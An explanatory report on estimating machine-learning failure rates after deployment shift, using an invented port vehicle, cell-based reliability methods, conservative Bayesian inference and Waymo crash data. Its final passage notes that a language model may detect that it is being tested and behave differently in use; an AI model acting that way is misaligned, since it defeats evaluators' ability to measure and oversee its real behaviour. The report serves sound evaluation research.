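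This shortcut makes the first condition harder to meet. If $x$ is the whole image, the condition only requires that the correct answer for a given image stays the same, which is nearly always true of obstacles. If $x$ is "night", the classifier must miss 8% of obstacles on nights in the port too. This is a substantial assumption because the images come from only two of the four terminals and only from April to September. If the true rate on port nights were 12%, the true average would be 6.5%, but the calculation would not reveal this.

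Using the whole image as $x$ avoids this assumption, but then the engineers have to estimate the weights, commonly by training a second classifier to tell reference images from port images. This training needs no obstacle labels. With equal numbers of both kinds of image, a reference image that this classifier assigns to the port with probability $g$ gets a weight of $g/(1-g)$. If $g$ is 0.8, the weight is 4.

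Images have many features, and *Stratified Learning* (2021) warns that the variance of weighted estimates may rise sharply with the number of features. The second classifier can also separate the two sets perfectly using something unrelated to obstacles, such as a faint mark that the port's camera leaves in one corner. All the reference images then get a weight of zero, and there is no estimate. So it is usually better to choose a few features that plausibly affect the error rate.

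### Why the interval widens

The original 1.7% has a margin of about ±0.25 percentage points at 95% confidence. The reweighted 4.5% has one of about ±0.85. Its squared standard error is the sum of a day term and a night term:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = 0.5^2\cdot\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{9000} + 0.5^2\cdot\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{1000}$$

The standard error is 0.43 points, and the margin is 1.96 times that. The night term makes up more than 98% of the sum because half of the estimate now depends on a tenth of the images. Adding a thousand night images would reduce the margin to ±0.60 points, while adding a thousand day images would reduce it by less than a thousandth of a point.

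A common summary of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of unweighted examples that would be about as informative as the weighted sample. As a fraction of $n$, it is roughly 1 divided by the average squared weight. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) explains that a fraction of 1/2 means the weighted sample is as informative as $n/2$ unweighted examples. In the port, the average squared weight is 2.78, so the 10,000 images are about as informative as 3,600 unweighted ones.

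Even the effective sample size is too optimistic here, because its formula uses only the weights and the misses in this test are concentrated among the images with large weights. The engineers would get the same margin of ±0.85 points from about 2,300 images sampled at random in the port. The effective sample size is a useful warning, but it can't replace calculating the standard error.

The loss grows quickly as the test becomes less like actual use. In one example from *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017), the variance of the weights grows exponentially as the reference data cover a narrower part of the target population. One response is to make the weights less extreme. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses raising them to a power below 1, which reduces the variance but also weakens the correction.

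That can be a good tradeoff when training a model, but it is a bad one when reporting a failure rate. If the port engineers took the square root of each weight and rescaled, night would count for 25% of the total, and they would report a failure rate of 2.75% with a margin of ±0.45 points. That interval is narrower than the one from the original weights, but it doesn't contain 4.5%.

All these margins are valid only if the images are independent. Suppose the 1,000 night images show only 100 obstacles, with ten near-identical pictures of each, and the classifier always gets all ten right or all ten wrong. The engineers then have only 100 independent night results, and the margin becomes about ±2.7 points. They should count obstacles or drives, not frames, when they calculate the margin.

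### An uncertain operational profile

The 50% share of night encounters must also be estimated. With the two miss rates fixed, each 10-point increase in that share raises the estimated overall miss rate by 0.7 points. If the engineers took the 50% from a log of 100 obstacles, the true share could easily be anywhere from 40% to 60%, giving estimates from 3.8% to 5.2%. Combining this uncertainty with the sampling error of the test widens the margin from ±0.85 to about ±1.1 points. A longer log would reduce the added uncertainty, whereas more night images would not. The log needs to record only the time of each encounter, not the classifier's result.

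For very short logs, *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses a range of prior beliefs about usage instead of a single one. It divides the possible inputs into subdomains by features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task. It fixes the total weight $s$ given to prior belief, but allows any distribution of that weight across the subdomains. If $m_k$ of $M$ logged inputs fall in subdomain $k$, that subdomain's expected share of inputs lies between $m_k/(M+s)$ and $(m_k+s)/(M+s)$.

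With $s = 2$ and a log of ten obstacles, five of them at night, the expected night share is between 42% and 58%, which puts the miss rate between 3.9% and 5.1%. With 100 logged obstacles, the miss rate range shrinks to 4.4% to 4.6%. These ranges reflect only the choice of prior and don't include the chance variation in a small log.

A poor guess about the profile can matter more than the quality of the test. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions resemble the first set four times out of five, and the second set otherwise, would expect about 84% correct answers. With the proportions reversed, the figure would be about 62%. These mixes were illustrative and had not been measured in use. The profile of a general-purpose model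 usually hasn't been measured either, because it covers combinations of intent, language and expertise, many of which are rare.

### Bounds for a condition that nobody tested

Fog violates the second condition because the reference data contain no foggy images to reweight. Suppose 5% of the obstacles encountered in use are in fog, and the other 95% are still split evenly between clear days and clear nights. The tested conditions then contribute 0.95 × 4.5%, or about 4.3%, to the overall miss rate. The overall rate could be anywhere from about 4.3%, if the classifier misses no obstacles in fog, to about 9.3%, if it misses all of them. The test data alone can't narrow this range. Including the sampling error for the tested conditions widens it to about 3.5% to 10.1%.

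Reweighting software may give no warning of this. Without foggy images in the test, there are no extreme weights to notice, and a program that rescales the weights to add up to 100% returns 4.5%, which assumes that fog is exactly as difficult as the average of the other conditions. For parts of the input space that an assessor doesn't have the resources to examine, Zhao and colleagues mention either setting the failure rate to the worst case, 1, or using an average from the parts already examined. The average is hard to justify for fog, because staff deleted those images for poor visibility, which is also a reason to expect more errors.

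If a backup of the deleted images exists, the engineers should label some of them. Suppose they recover 100 that show obstacles, and the classifier misses 20. The estimated overall failure rate becomes 5.3%, with a margin of about ±0.9 points. Those 100 images could replace a 5-point gap with a margin hardly wider than the one for the tested conditions. The engineers could also remove fog from the operational design domain and keep the vehicle parked when it is foggy, if something can detect fog reliably.

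The even split between clear days and clear nights is another assumption, and a common one. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates a component's failure rate for each of eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day. It represents beliefs about each condition and multiplies them to get the probability of each combination, which is correct if the conditions are independent. In the port, multiplying would put half of the fog at night. If fog came only at night, clear nights would account for 45% of use instead of 47.5%, and the bounds would be 4.1% and 9.1%. The difference is small here, but it could be large for a combination that is much more dangerous than its parts. A log that records the conditions together avoids the problem.

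### Dividing the inputs into small cells

Day and night are two very large cells, and the classifier's error rate surely varies within each. Dong, Huang and colleagues go to the other extreme in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, where they divide the input space into cells so small that each should contain only one correct answer. Their formula is the same weighted average, $\lambda = \sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i \lambda_i$, where $\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the probability that an input falls in cell $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the failure rate inside it. They then feed the result into fault trees for a whole system, such as an underwater vehicle. Their main example is a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which a model has to classify points in a square with sides of length 1. The estimate takes four steps:

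1. *Divide the inputs into cells.* In real datasets, inputs with different correct labels tend to keep a minimum distance from each other, which the authors write as $2r$. They estimate $r$ from the data as 0.004013 and choose cells with sides of 0.004, which makes 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. *Estimate the probability of each cell.* They place a smooth bump on every data point and add up the bumps, a technique called kernel density estimation. The height at the centre of a cell, multiplied by its area, gives $\mathrm{Op}_i$. Repeating this on random resamples of the data gives its variance.
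3. *Estimate the failure rate within each cell.* Existing data points provide the correct label. If a cell has none, the model's own majority answer on random points serves as the label. If a cell contains points with different labels, the authors set its failure rate to 1. Otherwise they draw random points from the cell and count how many the model gets wrong.
4. *Combine the estimates.* They multiply and add the averages, and calculate the variance of the total on the assumption that all the cell estimates are independent:

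$$\mathrm{Var}[\lambda] = \sum_i \left( E[\lambda_i]^2\,\mathrm{Var}[\mathrm{Op}_i] + E[\mathrm{Op}_i]^2\,\mathrm{Var}[\lambda_i] + \mathrm{Var}[\lambda_i]\,\mathrm{Var}[\mathrm{Op}_i] \right)$$

An upper limit with 97.5% confidence is the estimate plus 1.96 standard deviations.

The first row below shows the result for the square. The other two are from Zhao and colleagues, who applied their earlier version of the method to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

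| Dataset | Test error | Unweighted average over cells | Weighted by estimated profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 0.0180 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 |
| MNIST | 0.0235 | 0.106615 | 0.036517 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0853 | 0.238138 | 0.234419 |

In the square, weighting raises the average by 64% because the data are densest near the middle, where the border between the two classes runs and the model makes most of its mistakes. On MNIST, weighting lowers the average by about two thirds, so the model must do better in the common cells than in the rare ones. On CIFAR-10 it changes almost nothing, because the estimated profile is nearly flat. These profiles describe how the datasets are distributed rather than the inputs to a deployed system, so the experiments demonstrate the method but don't test it against failures in use.

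The paper's upper limits for its three artificial datasets are correct only if the table column headed "variance" contains standard deviations. For the square, the table gives an estimate of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper limit of 0.004899. A variance of 0.000004 would mean a standard deviation of 0.002 and an upper limit of about 0.0088.

### How far to trust the cell estimate

With that reading, the method's estimate of the model's failure rate in the square is supposed to be accurate to within about 0.2%, but the test error is nearly four times the estimate. The authors attribute the difference to the model's robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change its answer. But they also assume that their data represent the operational profile. If the test points do too, the ordinary test error is an unbiased estimate of $\lambda$, whether or not the model is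 robust. Unless the test set was small, the cell method is probably missing errors.

Cells without data are one place where the majority vote is likely to be wrong. If the model is consistently wrong throughout such a cell, its majority answer becomes the "correct" label and the cell gets an estimated failure rate of zero. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the majority vote is a strong assumption where the model does worse than random guessing, and they suggest paying people to label those regions. Finding these regions is difficult because nobody has data from them.

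The assumption that each cell has only one label depends on $r$, which is estimated as the smallest distance found so far between points with different labels. More data from the same source can only reduce this estimate. The proposed remedy is to monitor $r$ during operation and redraw the cells when it changes. Cells with mixed labels are less of a concern because they are assigned a failure rate of 1, which errs on the safe side.

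Independence is harder to defend because the bumps in step 2 have a width of 0.2, 50 times the side of a cell. Neighbouring cells therefore get their probabilities from almost the same data points, so their errors are similar. The authors concede this difficulty and assume independence to keep the mathematics manageable. With 62,500 cells, perfectly correlated errors could make the true standard deviation up to 250 times the calculated one (the square root of the number of cells). That would raise the upper limit from 0.0049 to about 0.0069, still far below the test error of 0.018, so correlation can explain why the interval is too narrow but not why the estimate is so low.

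Images create a further difficulty because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Adding a third dimension to the square would require 15.6 million cells of the same size, and a small photograph has thousands of dimensions. Zhao and colleagues therefore compressed each image with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to describe an image with a few numbers and to reconstruct it from them. They used 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and estimated the profile in this compressed space. They then examined only the most probable cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the reported 6.74 seconds per cell, CIFAR-10 would take about 43 hours on a single machine.

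The profile can represent only the differences between inputs that survive compression. In the underwater study, the reconstructed images kept the main features of the objects and blurred the background. This is harmless unless the background affects the classifier, as it would if the model had learned to rely on snow there. In the port, compression might remove a dark obstacle against dark tarmac. An autoencoder trained without foggy images might also place a foggy image among the clear ones, so the profile would not show the fog.

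The later version by Dong and colleagues replaces the most probable cells with a random sample of small regions around existing data points, and weights each region by its estimated probability. This seems to count the profile twice. If the data already follow the profile and every point is equally likely to be chosen, common inputs appear more often in the sample even without weighting. For example, if two equally large regions hold 80% and 20% of the data, weighting the sampled points by density would make the regions count for 94% and 6%. The figures in the table above don't have this problem, because Zhao and colleagues weighted cells, not data points.

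The method assumes that real inputs are spread evenly within each cell. For images, this means treating real inputs as known pictures with random changes to their pixels. Image models trained in the ordinary way are sensitive to such changes, which explains why the estimates for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are higher than the test error.

Dong and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which a model learns from images altered to mislead it. On CIFAR-10 it nearly doubled the test error, from 8.5% to 16.3%, but lowered the estimated failure rate. Which model is better in use depends on whether the camera delivers clean or noisy pictures, and the cell method relies on an assumption about which it will be. For a small ground robot that had to recognise traffic signs, they found that adversarial training could make reliability worse because the model lost too much accuracy on unaltered images.

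The largest assumption is that the available data represent the operational profile. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold, because developers often collect balanced data so that the model learns every category well. They suggest building a separate operational dataset from the records of similar products, simulation and expert judgement, which is feasible because the dataset needs no labels. Without that step, the method doesn't address the deployment gap. If the port engineers estimated the profile from their 10,000 test images, it would be 90% daylight, no matter how small the cells were.

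For most teams, a table with a dozen well-chosen conditions is probably a better start than thousands of cells. Anyone can check the share and the miss rate in each row, and empty rows are easy to see. The cell method is more useful for finding regions where small changes to an input alter the answer, because a test set contains few examples from those regions.

### When past outcomes are known for only some cases

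Reference data often come from records of earlier use, and someone's decisions determined which outcomes those records include. For example, a hospital knows the result of a blood test only for patients whose doctor ordered one. This is called the selective labels problem. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) studies what happens when this problem coincides with a covariate shift, as when a hospital wants to adopt a model that another hospital has evaluated on its own patients.

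Their formula uses one weight for each problem. Let $L$ be the loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise in the simplest case. $D$ is 1 if somebody recorded the outcome and 0 if not, and $q(X)$ is the probability of recording it for a case with features $X$. The expected loss in the new place is an average over cases from the old one:

$$\psi = E\left[w(X)\,\frac{D}{q(X)}\,L\right]$$

As before, the importance weight $w(X)$ is the frequency of cases with a given $X$ in the new place divided by their frequency in the old one. Dividing $D$ by $q(X)$ lets each recorded case also represent similar unrecorded cases.

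A hypothetical second port illustrates how the weights work. The same classifier encountered 1,500 obstacles there by day and 500 at night. Staff checked the outcomes of 1,200 day cases and found 12 misses, then checked 100 night cases and found 8.

- The raw rate is 20 misses in 1,300 checked cases, or 1.5%.
- Staff checked 80% of the day cases and 20% of the night cases. Dividing the misses by these shares gives 15 and 40, so the second port's own miss rate is 55 in 2,000, or 2.75%.
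- In the first port, half of the obstacles appear at night instead of a quarter. The day misses therefore get a weight of 2/3 and the night misses a weight of 2. That makes 10 + 80 = 90 in 2,000, or 4.5%.

The final figure rests mostly on eight night misses, each counted ten times, so it is very noisy. Ulichney and Coston use double machine learning to reduce their dependence on such weights. They first fit a model on the recorded cases to predict the loss from a case's features, and average its predictions over the unlabelled cases in the new place. They then use the weighted recorded cases only to correct the model's errors. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the predicted losses and in the weights, so it is small if either is accurate. They fit these models on one part of the data and calculate the estimate on another, so that the models are not tested on the data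 used to fit them.

They tested it on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to American intensive care units. They trained a model on patients from one hospital and estimated its error in three others whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. The main experiment used real patients but simulated their outcomes and which outcomes were recorded, so the researchers could calculate the true error. Older patients had a higher risk and were less likely to have their outcomes recorded. Overall, about 30% of outcomes were recorded.

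The estimator that corrected for both covariate shift and selective recording had the least bias in all three hospitals. Correcting only for covariate shift gave biased estimates in all three, and the bias grew as recording depended more on age. Correcting only for selective recording gave estimates that were about right unless the patient mix had changed.

The advantage of correcting for both problems was less clear for total error, which includes random variation as well as bias. The shift-only estimator did about as well in one hospital, and the recording-only estimator did about as well in another. In the third, the intervals were too wide to rank the methods. The experiment therefore supports correcting for both problems, but doing so might not give a more accurate estimate when there are few recorded cases.

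A second experiment used real laboratory results, such as a marker of heart strain and the oxygen level in the blood. The new method estimated a significantly higher error than the uncorrected figure for the heart marker in two of the hospitals and for low oxygen in one. Nobody can tell which figure is closer to the truth, because there are no results for patients whose doctors didn't order the test.

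The method also assumes that recording depends only on features in the data. The model's features were mainly demographics, admission details and the type of unit. A doctor who orders a test because a patient looks grey uses information that none of these features contain. Ulichney and Coston note that unmeasured severity could violate the assumption, and that the assumption can't be tested directly with the available data. In simulations where a hidden variable affected both the recording and the outcome, all the estimators became more biased as the variable's influence grew, though theirs was comparatively robust to mild violations.

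The second port has the same weakness if its staff tended to check the encounters in which the vehicle braked late. The checked cases would then contain too many misses, and the estimate would be too high even after dividing by 80% and 20%. If staff checked a random sample of night encounters, even a small one, the selection could not depend on how an encounter had looked.

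## How much testing a reliability claim needs

The engineers' 4.5% estimate for the port classifier is based on 170 observed misses. Safety requirements usually concern much rarer events, and testing may produce no failures. Suppose the port requires a failure rate below one in 1,000 encounters with an obstacle, where a failure means that the vehicle doesn't stop in time. Each test is now one encounter, sampled from the operational profile. The vehicle might meet this requirement even though its classifier misses 4.5% of obstacle images, because the camera takes many images of each obstacle. This requirement and all the port figures below are invented.

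### The 3/b rule

If the failure rate is $b$ and the encounters are independent, the vehicle gets through $n$ of them without a failure with probability $(1-b)^n$. For 95% confidence, the engineers need enough encounters to make this probability 5%:

$$(1-b)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-b)} \approx \frac{3}{b}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is very close to −3 and $\ln(1-b)$ is close to $-b$ when $b$ is small. For a bound of 1 in 1,000, the exact requirement is 2,995 encounters, which takes five months if the vehicle meets 20 obstacles a day. One failure during the test raises the requirement to about $4.7/b$, and two failures raise it to about $6.3/b$.

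A vehicle that is better than the port requires can still be likely to fail such a test. One that fails once in 2,000 encounters has half the failure rate the port allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 encounters without a failure. At one failure in 10,000, the chance is 74%. The engineers should therefore aim for a failure rate about a tenth of the one they want to demonstrate.

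### Mileage for self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016) is the classic account of how infeasible this becomes for cars. Zhao, Salako and colleagues recount its main figures in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse takes 275 million miles without a fatality. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If the cars have 20% fewer fatal accidents per mile than human drivers, demonstrating the improvement takes about 5 billion miles, during which they would have about 43 fatal accidents.

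Since then, one company has almost reached the smaller figure. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. But Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* mentions a death in the federal crash reports for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car. An engineer could reasonably decide not to count this as a failure of the Waymo car, but the human death rate includes accidents that were someone else's fault. With one fatality, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo added 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would reach 5 billion in a little over 23 years.

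Less severe crashes are common enough to compare now. Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, provides some independent support. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), but its study covered only about 50 million miles.

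Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that Waymo's comparison excludes motorways, covers cities with almost no snow and can't account for every difference, such as the time of day. The IIHS's president, quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), also considers current data collection inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Waymo's comparison is still strong evidence that its cars cause fewer injuries in those cities. Extending it to deaths requires assuming that fatal crashes fall about as much as serious ones.

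### Conservative Bayesian inference

The 95% in the $3/b$ rule means that a vehicle that violates the requirement would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular vehicle meets the requirement. To calculate that probability, an assessor needs a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates that represents their beliefs before the test. The assessor then uses Bayes' theorem to combine the prior with the test results.

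Few assessors can justify a complete distribution, so they often choose a mathematically convenient one. Zhao and colleagues warn that this adds assumptions nobody has evidence for, and that these strongly affect the result when the test produces few or no failures.

With conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, an assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the assessor uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the test.

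Let $a$ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a target $\varepsilon$, and let $b$ be the looser bound that the assessor wants to demonstrate. The lowest confidence consistent with the stated belief is

$$\frac{aL_2}{aL_2+(1-a)L_1}$$

$L_1$ and $L_2$ are likelihoods, meaning probabilities of the observed test results at a given failure rate. $L_2$ is the smallest likelihood among the rates that meet the target, and $L_1$ is the largest among the rates above $b$. Under the least favourable prior, a vehicle that meets the target therefore has the rate that makes the results least probable, and a vehicle with a rate above $b$ has the rate that makes them most probable.

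After $n$ tests without a failure, $L_2 = (1-\varepsilon)^n$, because the good vehicle least likely to pass every test is one that only just meets the target. Similarly, $L_1 = (1-b)^n$, because the bad vehicle most likely to pass every test has a failure probability just above $b$.

Suppose the port's assessor is 90% confident that the vehicle fails at most once in 10,000 encounters and wants to be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000. After 830 tests without a failure, $L_2$ is 0.920 and $L_1$ is 0.436. The result is 0.828 / (0.828 + 0.044), which is 95%. With other levels of prior confidence, the number of tests changes a lot:

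| Prior confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The method requires fewer tests than the $3/b$ rule only if the prior confidence is above about 56%. At 95% it requires none, because the assessor has already assumed the conclusion. No amount of testing can support a bound tighter than the target, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it.

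For cars, Zhao and colleagues set the target at a hundredth of the human fatality rate. With 90% prior confidence that the cars meet it, 69 million fatality-free miles are enough to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers, compared with 476 million miles at 10% prior confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise notes that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the required testing to a feasible amount.

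The method makes conservative assumptions about everything except $a$. If the port's assessor sets $a$ at 90% when the evidence supports only 50%, the 830 tests justify a confidence of 68%, not 95%.

### What could justify the prior

The classifier misses 4.5% of obstacle images, so its test results alone can't justify believing in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. That confidence has to come from the rest of the system. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as one that brings the vehicle to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. The port vehicle, for example, might have a separate distance sensor that cuts the power whenever something is too close.

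To put a number on the belief, the assessor could look at similar subsystems that engineers verified in the same way and find the fraction that had no dangerous faults after long use. Zhao and colleagues would make that fraction somewhat more conservative to allow for doubts about the quality of the data. With only a few comparable systems, the estimate is very uncertain. If nine out of ten had no dangerous faults, the long-run fraction could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, and at 55% the port would need more than 3,000 tests.

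*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* presents its cell-by-cell estimate partly as a source of prior knowledge for machine-learning components. That estimate can fall far below the ordinary test error, so it could easily make an assessor overconfident.

Expert judgement is another source. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026), Salako and Muhammad describe interviews in which experts consider scenarios of success and failure and say how much each would surprise them. Assessors of American nuclear plants have used formal procedures of this kind. These procedures make a judgement transparent and repeatable, but no prior is objectively correct. If several values of $a$ are defensible, Salako and Muhammad recommend checking how much the conclusion depends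 on the choice. An assessor at the port who could defend any value between 50% and 90% should plan for 3,270 tests.

### After the first failure

Salako and Muhammad's paper is mainly about incomplete records of failures. They consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening in a safe manoeuvre (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous one (a miss). A log might record that the monitor failed but not which kind of failure occurred.

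In the example, an assessor is 90% confident that the monitor fails at most about once in $10^{10}$ decisions and wants 95% confidence in a slightly looser bound. As long as the monitor doesn't fail, the number of tests needed is the same whether or not the assessor distinguishes false alarms from misses. But if it fails once after about $9 \times 10^{11}$ correct decisions, an assessor who distinguishes them needs about $10^{13}$ more correct decisions to get back to 95% confidence, while one who only counts failures needs about a thousandth as many.

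Even the $10^{13}$ figure depends on the strong prior belief that false alarms and misses each have a probability of at least $10^{-15}$. If the assessor can justify a minimum only for their combined probability, no finite number of successes restores the lost confidence.

These results follow from $L_2$, the likelihood for a good monitor. Suppose the one failure was a miss. A good monitor's failures might be almost all false alarms, with misses as rare as the assumed minimum allows. Such a monitor would be very unlikely to produce a miss, so $L_2$ is tiny. Without a minimum for misses, $L_2$ is zero and so is the guaranteed confidence, no matter how many successes follow. When the assessor counts misses and false alarms together, the observed failure is no longer so unlikely, because a good monitor with a total failure rate near the target will fail eventually.

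The thousandfold gap comes from extreme numbers. For a system with the port vehicle's targets, 90% prior confidence and a minimum of one in a million for each kind of failure, one failure raises the total number of tests from 830 to about 6,970 in the coarse analysis and about 8,500 in the detailed one. Lowering the minimum to one in a billion raises the detailed figure to about 16,200, although the minimum had no effect before any failure occurred. An assessor should therefore justify the minimum before testing starts, when nobody knows yet whether it will affect the number of tests.

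The two assessors are not equally cautious, even though both chose the least favourable prior. A prior is least favourable only for a particular model and particular evidence, and a model that doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure leaves out some of the ways a system could be bad. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who doesn't know which kinds of failure occurred can still be conservative by repeating the detailed calculation for every possible combination and reporting the lowest confidence. For two failures, the combinations are two false alarms, two misses, or one of each.

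Zhao and colleagues describe a related mistake, which is to use the worst-case prior for one measure when assessing another. The prior that gives the highest expected failure rate generally differs from the one that gives the lowest confidence in a bound on that rate. An assessor who uses one in place of the other gets an optimistic answer from an assumption meant to be pessimistic.

### When the tests are not independent

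All the figures so far assume that the tests are independent. But a vehicle may make several mistakes in a row after a sudden change in conditions, or pass hundreds of tests because the weather stayed dry. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, concluded that assuming independence can make reliability claims extremely optimistic.

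*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses a model with two unknowns: the failure rate, and the probability that one failure is followed by another. If the two are equal, the tests are independent. If the second is 1, every test repeats the result of the first, so a vehicle with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of passing them all, however many there are.

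Even a slight suspicion that test outcomes are dependent can greatly weaken a reliability claim. In one example, software passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the results support 99% confidence in a failure rate below 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor thinks there is a 0.35% chance that outcomes cluster, the same results support 99% confidence only in a failure rate below 1 in 10.

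In the port, suppose the assessor has 90% prior confidence in the target but also sees a 1% chance that outcomes cluster. The least favourable prior assigns that 1% to a vehicle slightly worse than 1 in 1,000 whose tests all have the same result. Reaching 95% confidence now takes about 1,010 tests instead of 830. Confidence peaks at 98% after about 4,400 tests and falls below 95% again after about 15,600. If the chance of clustering is 5%, confidence never exceeds 93%.

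More successes can reduce confidence because, after enough tests, even a vehicle that fails only once in 10,000 encounters would probably have failed. A record without failures then makes other explanations more plausible. The tests may have been too easy, or the people checking the results may have overlooked failures. A few recorded failures can help because they rule out the possibility that all tests have the same result. Confidence also wouldn't fall if the assessor could claim some probability that the system has no faults. Salako and Zhao consider that claim plausible for a simple reactor protection system but not for the software of a self-driving car.

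The decline depends partly on how little the assessor has claimed. The least favourable prior assumes that a good vehicle only just meets the target. If the assessor had evidence that it may be much better, a long clean record would be less suspicious. For the port, the ceiling of 93% matters more in practice than a decline after 15,600 tests. To raise the ceiling, the engineers need evidence that the outcomes don't cluster, so they should spread the encounters over seasons, terminals and times of day, and recheck a sample of the apparent successes.

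### After an update or a change of environment

A long test record applies to the software version tested and the conditions it ran in. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to periods between significant software updates or changes of environment. Waymo's 271 million miles go back to 2019, so they almost certainly include many software versions. Results can also vary by location. The IIHS study found 68% fewer crashes overall, but Clubic reports that in Austin the robotaxis crashed 4% more often than human drivers.

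Starting from zero after each update would waste relevant evidence. Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to carry some of it over, using the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. The same calculation applies when an unchanged vehicle moves to another city. The table below shows how much further failure-free testing the new version needs for 95% confidence, if the old version passed its own test with 90% prior confidence. The port figures apply Zhao and colleagues' formula to the old vehicle's 830 tests.

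| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Cars, after 69 million miles | Port vehicle, after 830 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million miles | about 240 tests |
| 80% | 170 million miles | about 2,190 tests |

With 80% confidence, the new version counterintuitively needs more testing than the old one did, because the assessor was 90% confident that the old version met its target and has made no such direct claim about the new one. The least favourable prior assigns the remaining 20% to the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the update made it unacceptable. A clean record for the old version is not evidence against that possibility, and a very long clean record makes it more likely. If independent evidence also supports 90% confidence in the new version, the assessor should use it.

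How confident engineers can be that a new version is no worse depends on the update. If they lower the threshold at which the port vehicle stops, it should still stop for every obstacle it stopped for before, so they can be almost certain that it won't miss more of them, though it will have more false alarms. They can be less sure after retraining the classifier, because two models with the same test score can behave differently in the field. Zhao and colleagues mention that simulation before release and libraries of regression tests, which check that old problems have not returned, could support a claim that the new version is no worse.

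They advise against relying on trends in the rate of disengagements, in which a human takes over from a self-driving car under test. The rate tends to fall as developers improve the software, but some disengagements are unnecessary, and drivers overlook some real dangers. A better car may also make its driver less attentive, so the count can fall partly because the driver notices less. A downward trend over many updates also doesn't guarantee that the latest update was an improvement.

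Salako and Muhammad list alternatives developed by other researchers. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) combine evidence from operation before a change with prior confidence that the software has no faults, but that confidence is hard to justify for a trained model. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose "confidence bootstrapping", in which an operator introduces vehicles in stages. At each stage, the record so far gives a conservative lower bound on the probability of operating without failure for a limited future period, and the operator expands the fleet as that bound improves. The port could apply this after an update by running the new version on one vehicle before installing it on the rest.

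## When a language model behaves differently in tests and in use

The port classifier cannot distinguish a test image from one taken by the vehicle's camera at work, so the engineers can estimate its failure rate by testing it on a representative sample of the images it will encounter. Language models are harder to test, including agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Their test scores predict their performance in real use poorly for three reasons: test prompts differ from real requests, some behaviours are so rare that they appear only at the scale of deployment, and a model may detect that it is being tested.

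### Prompts selected for difficulty

Developers often choose test prompts because they are likely to cause failures. OpenAI, for example, uses "Challenging Prompts", real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, warns that error rates on such prompts do not represent average traffic. Reweighting can't fix this, because the Challenging Prompts include no ordinary requests, just as the port's test included no fog.

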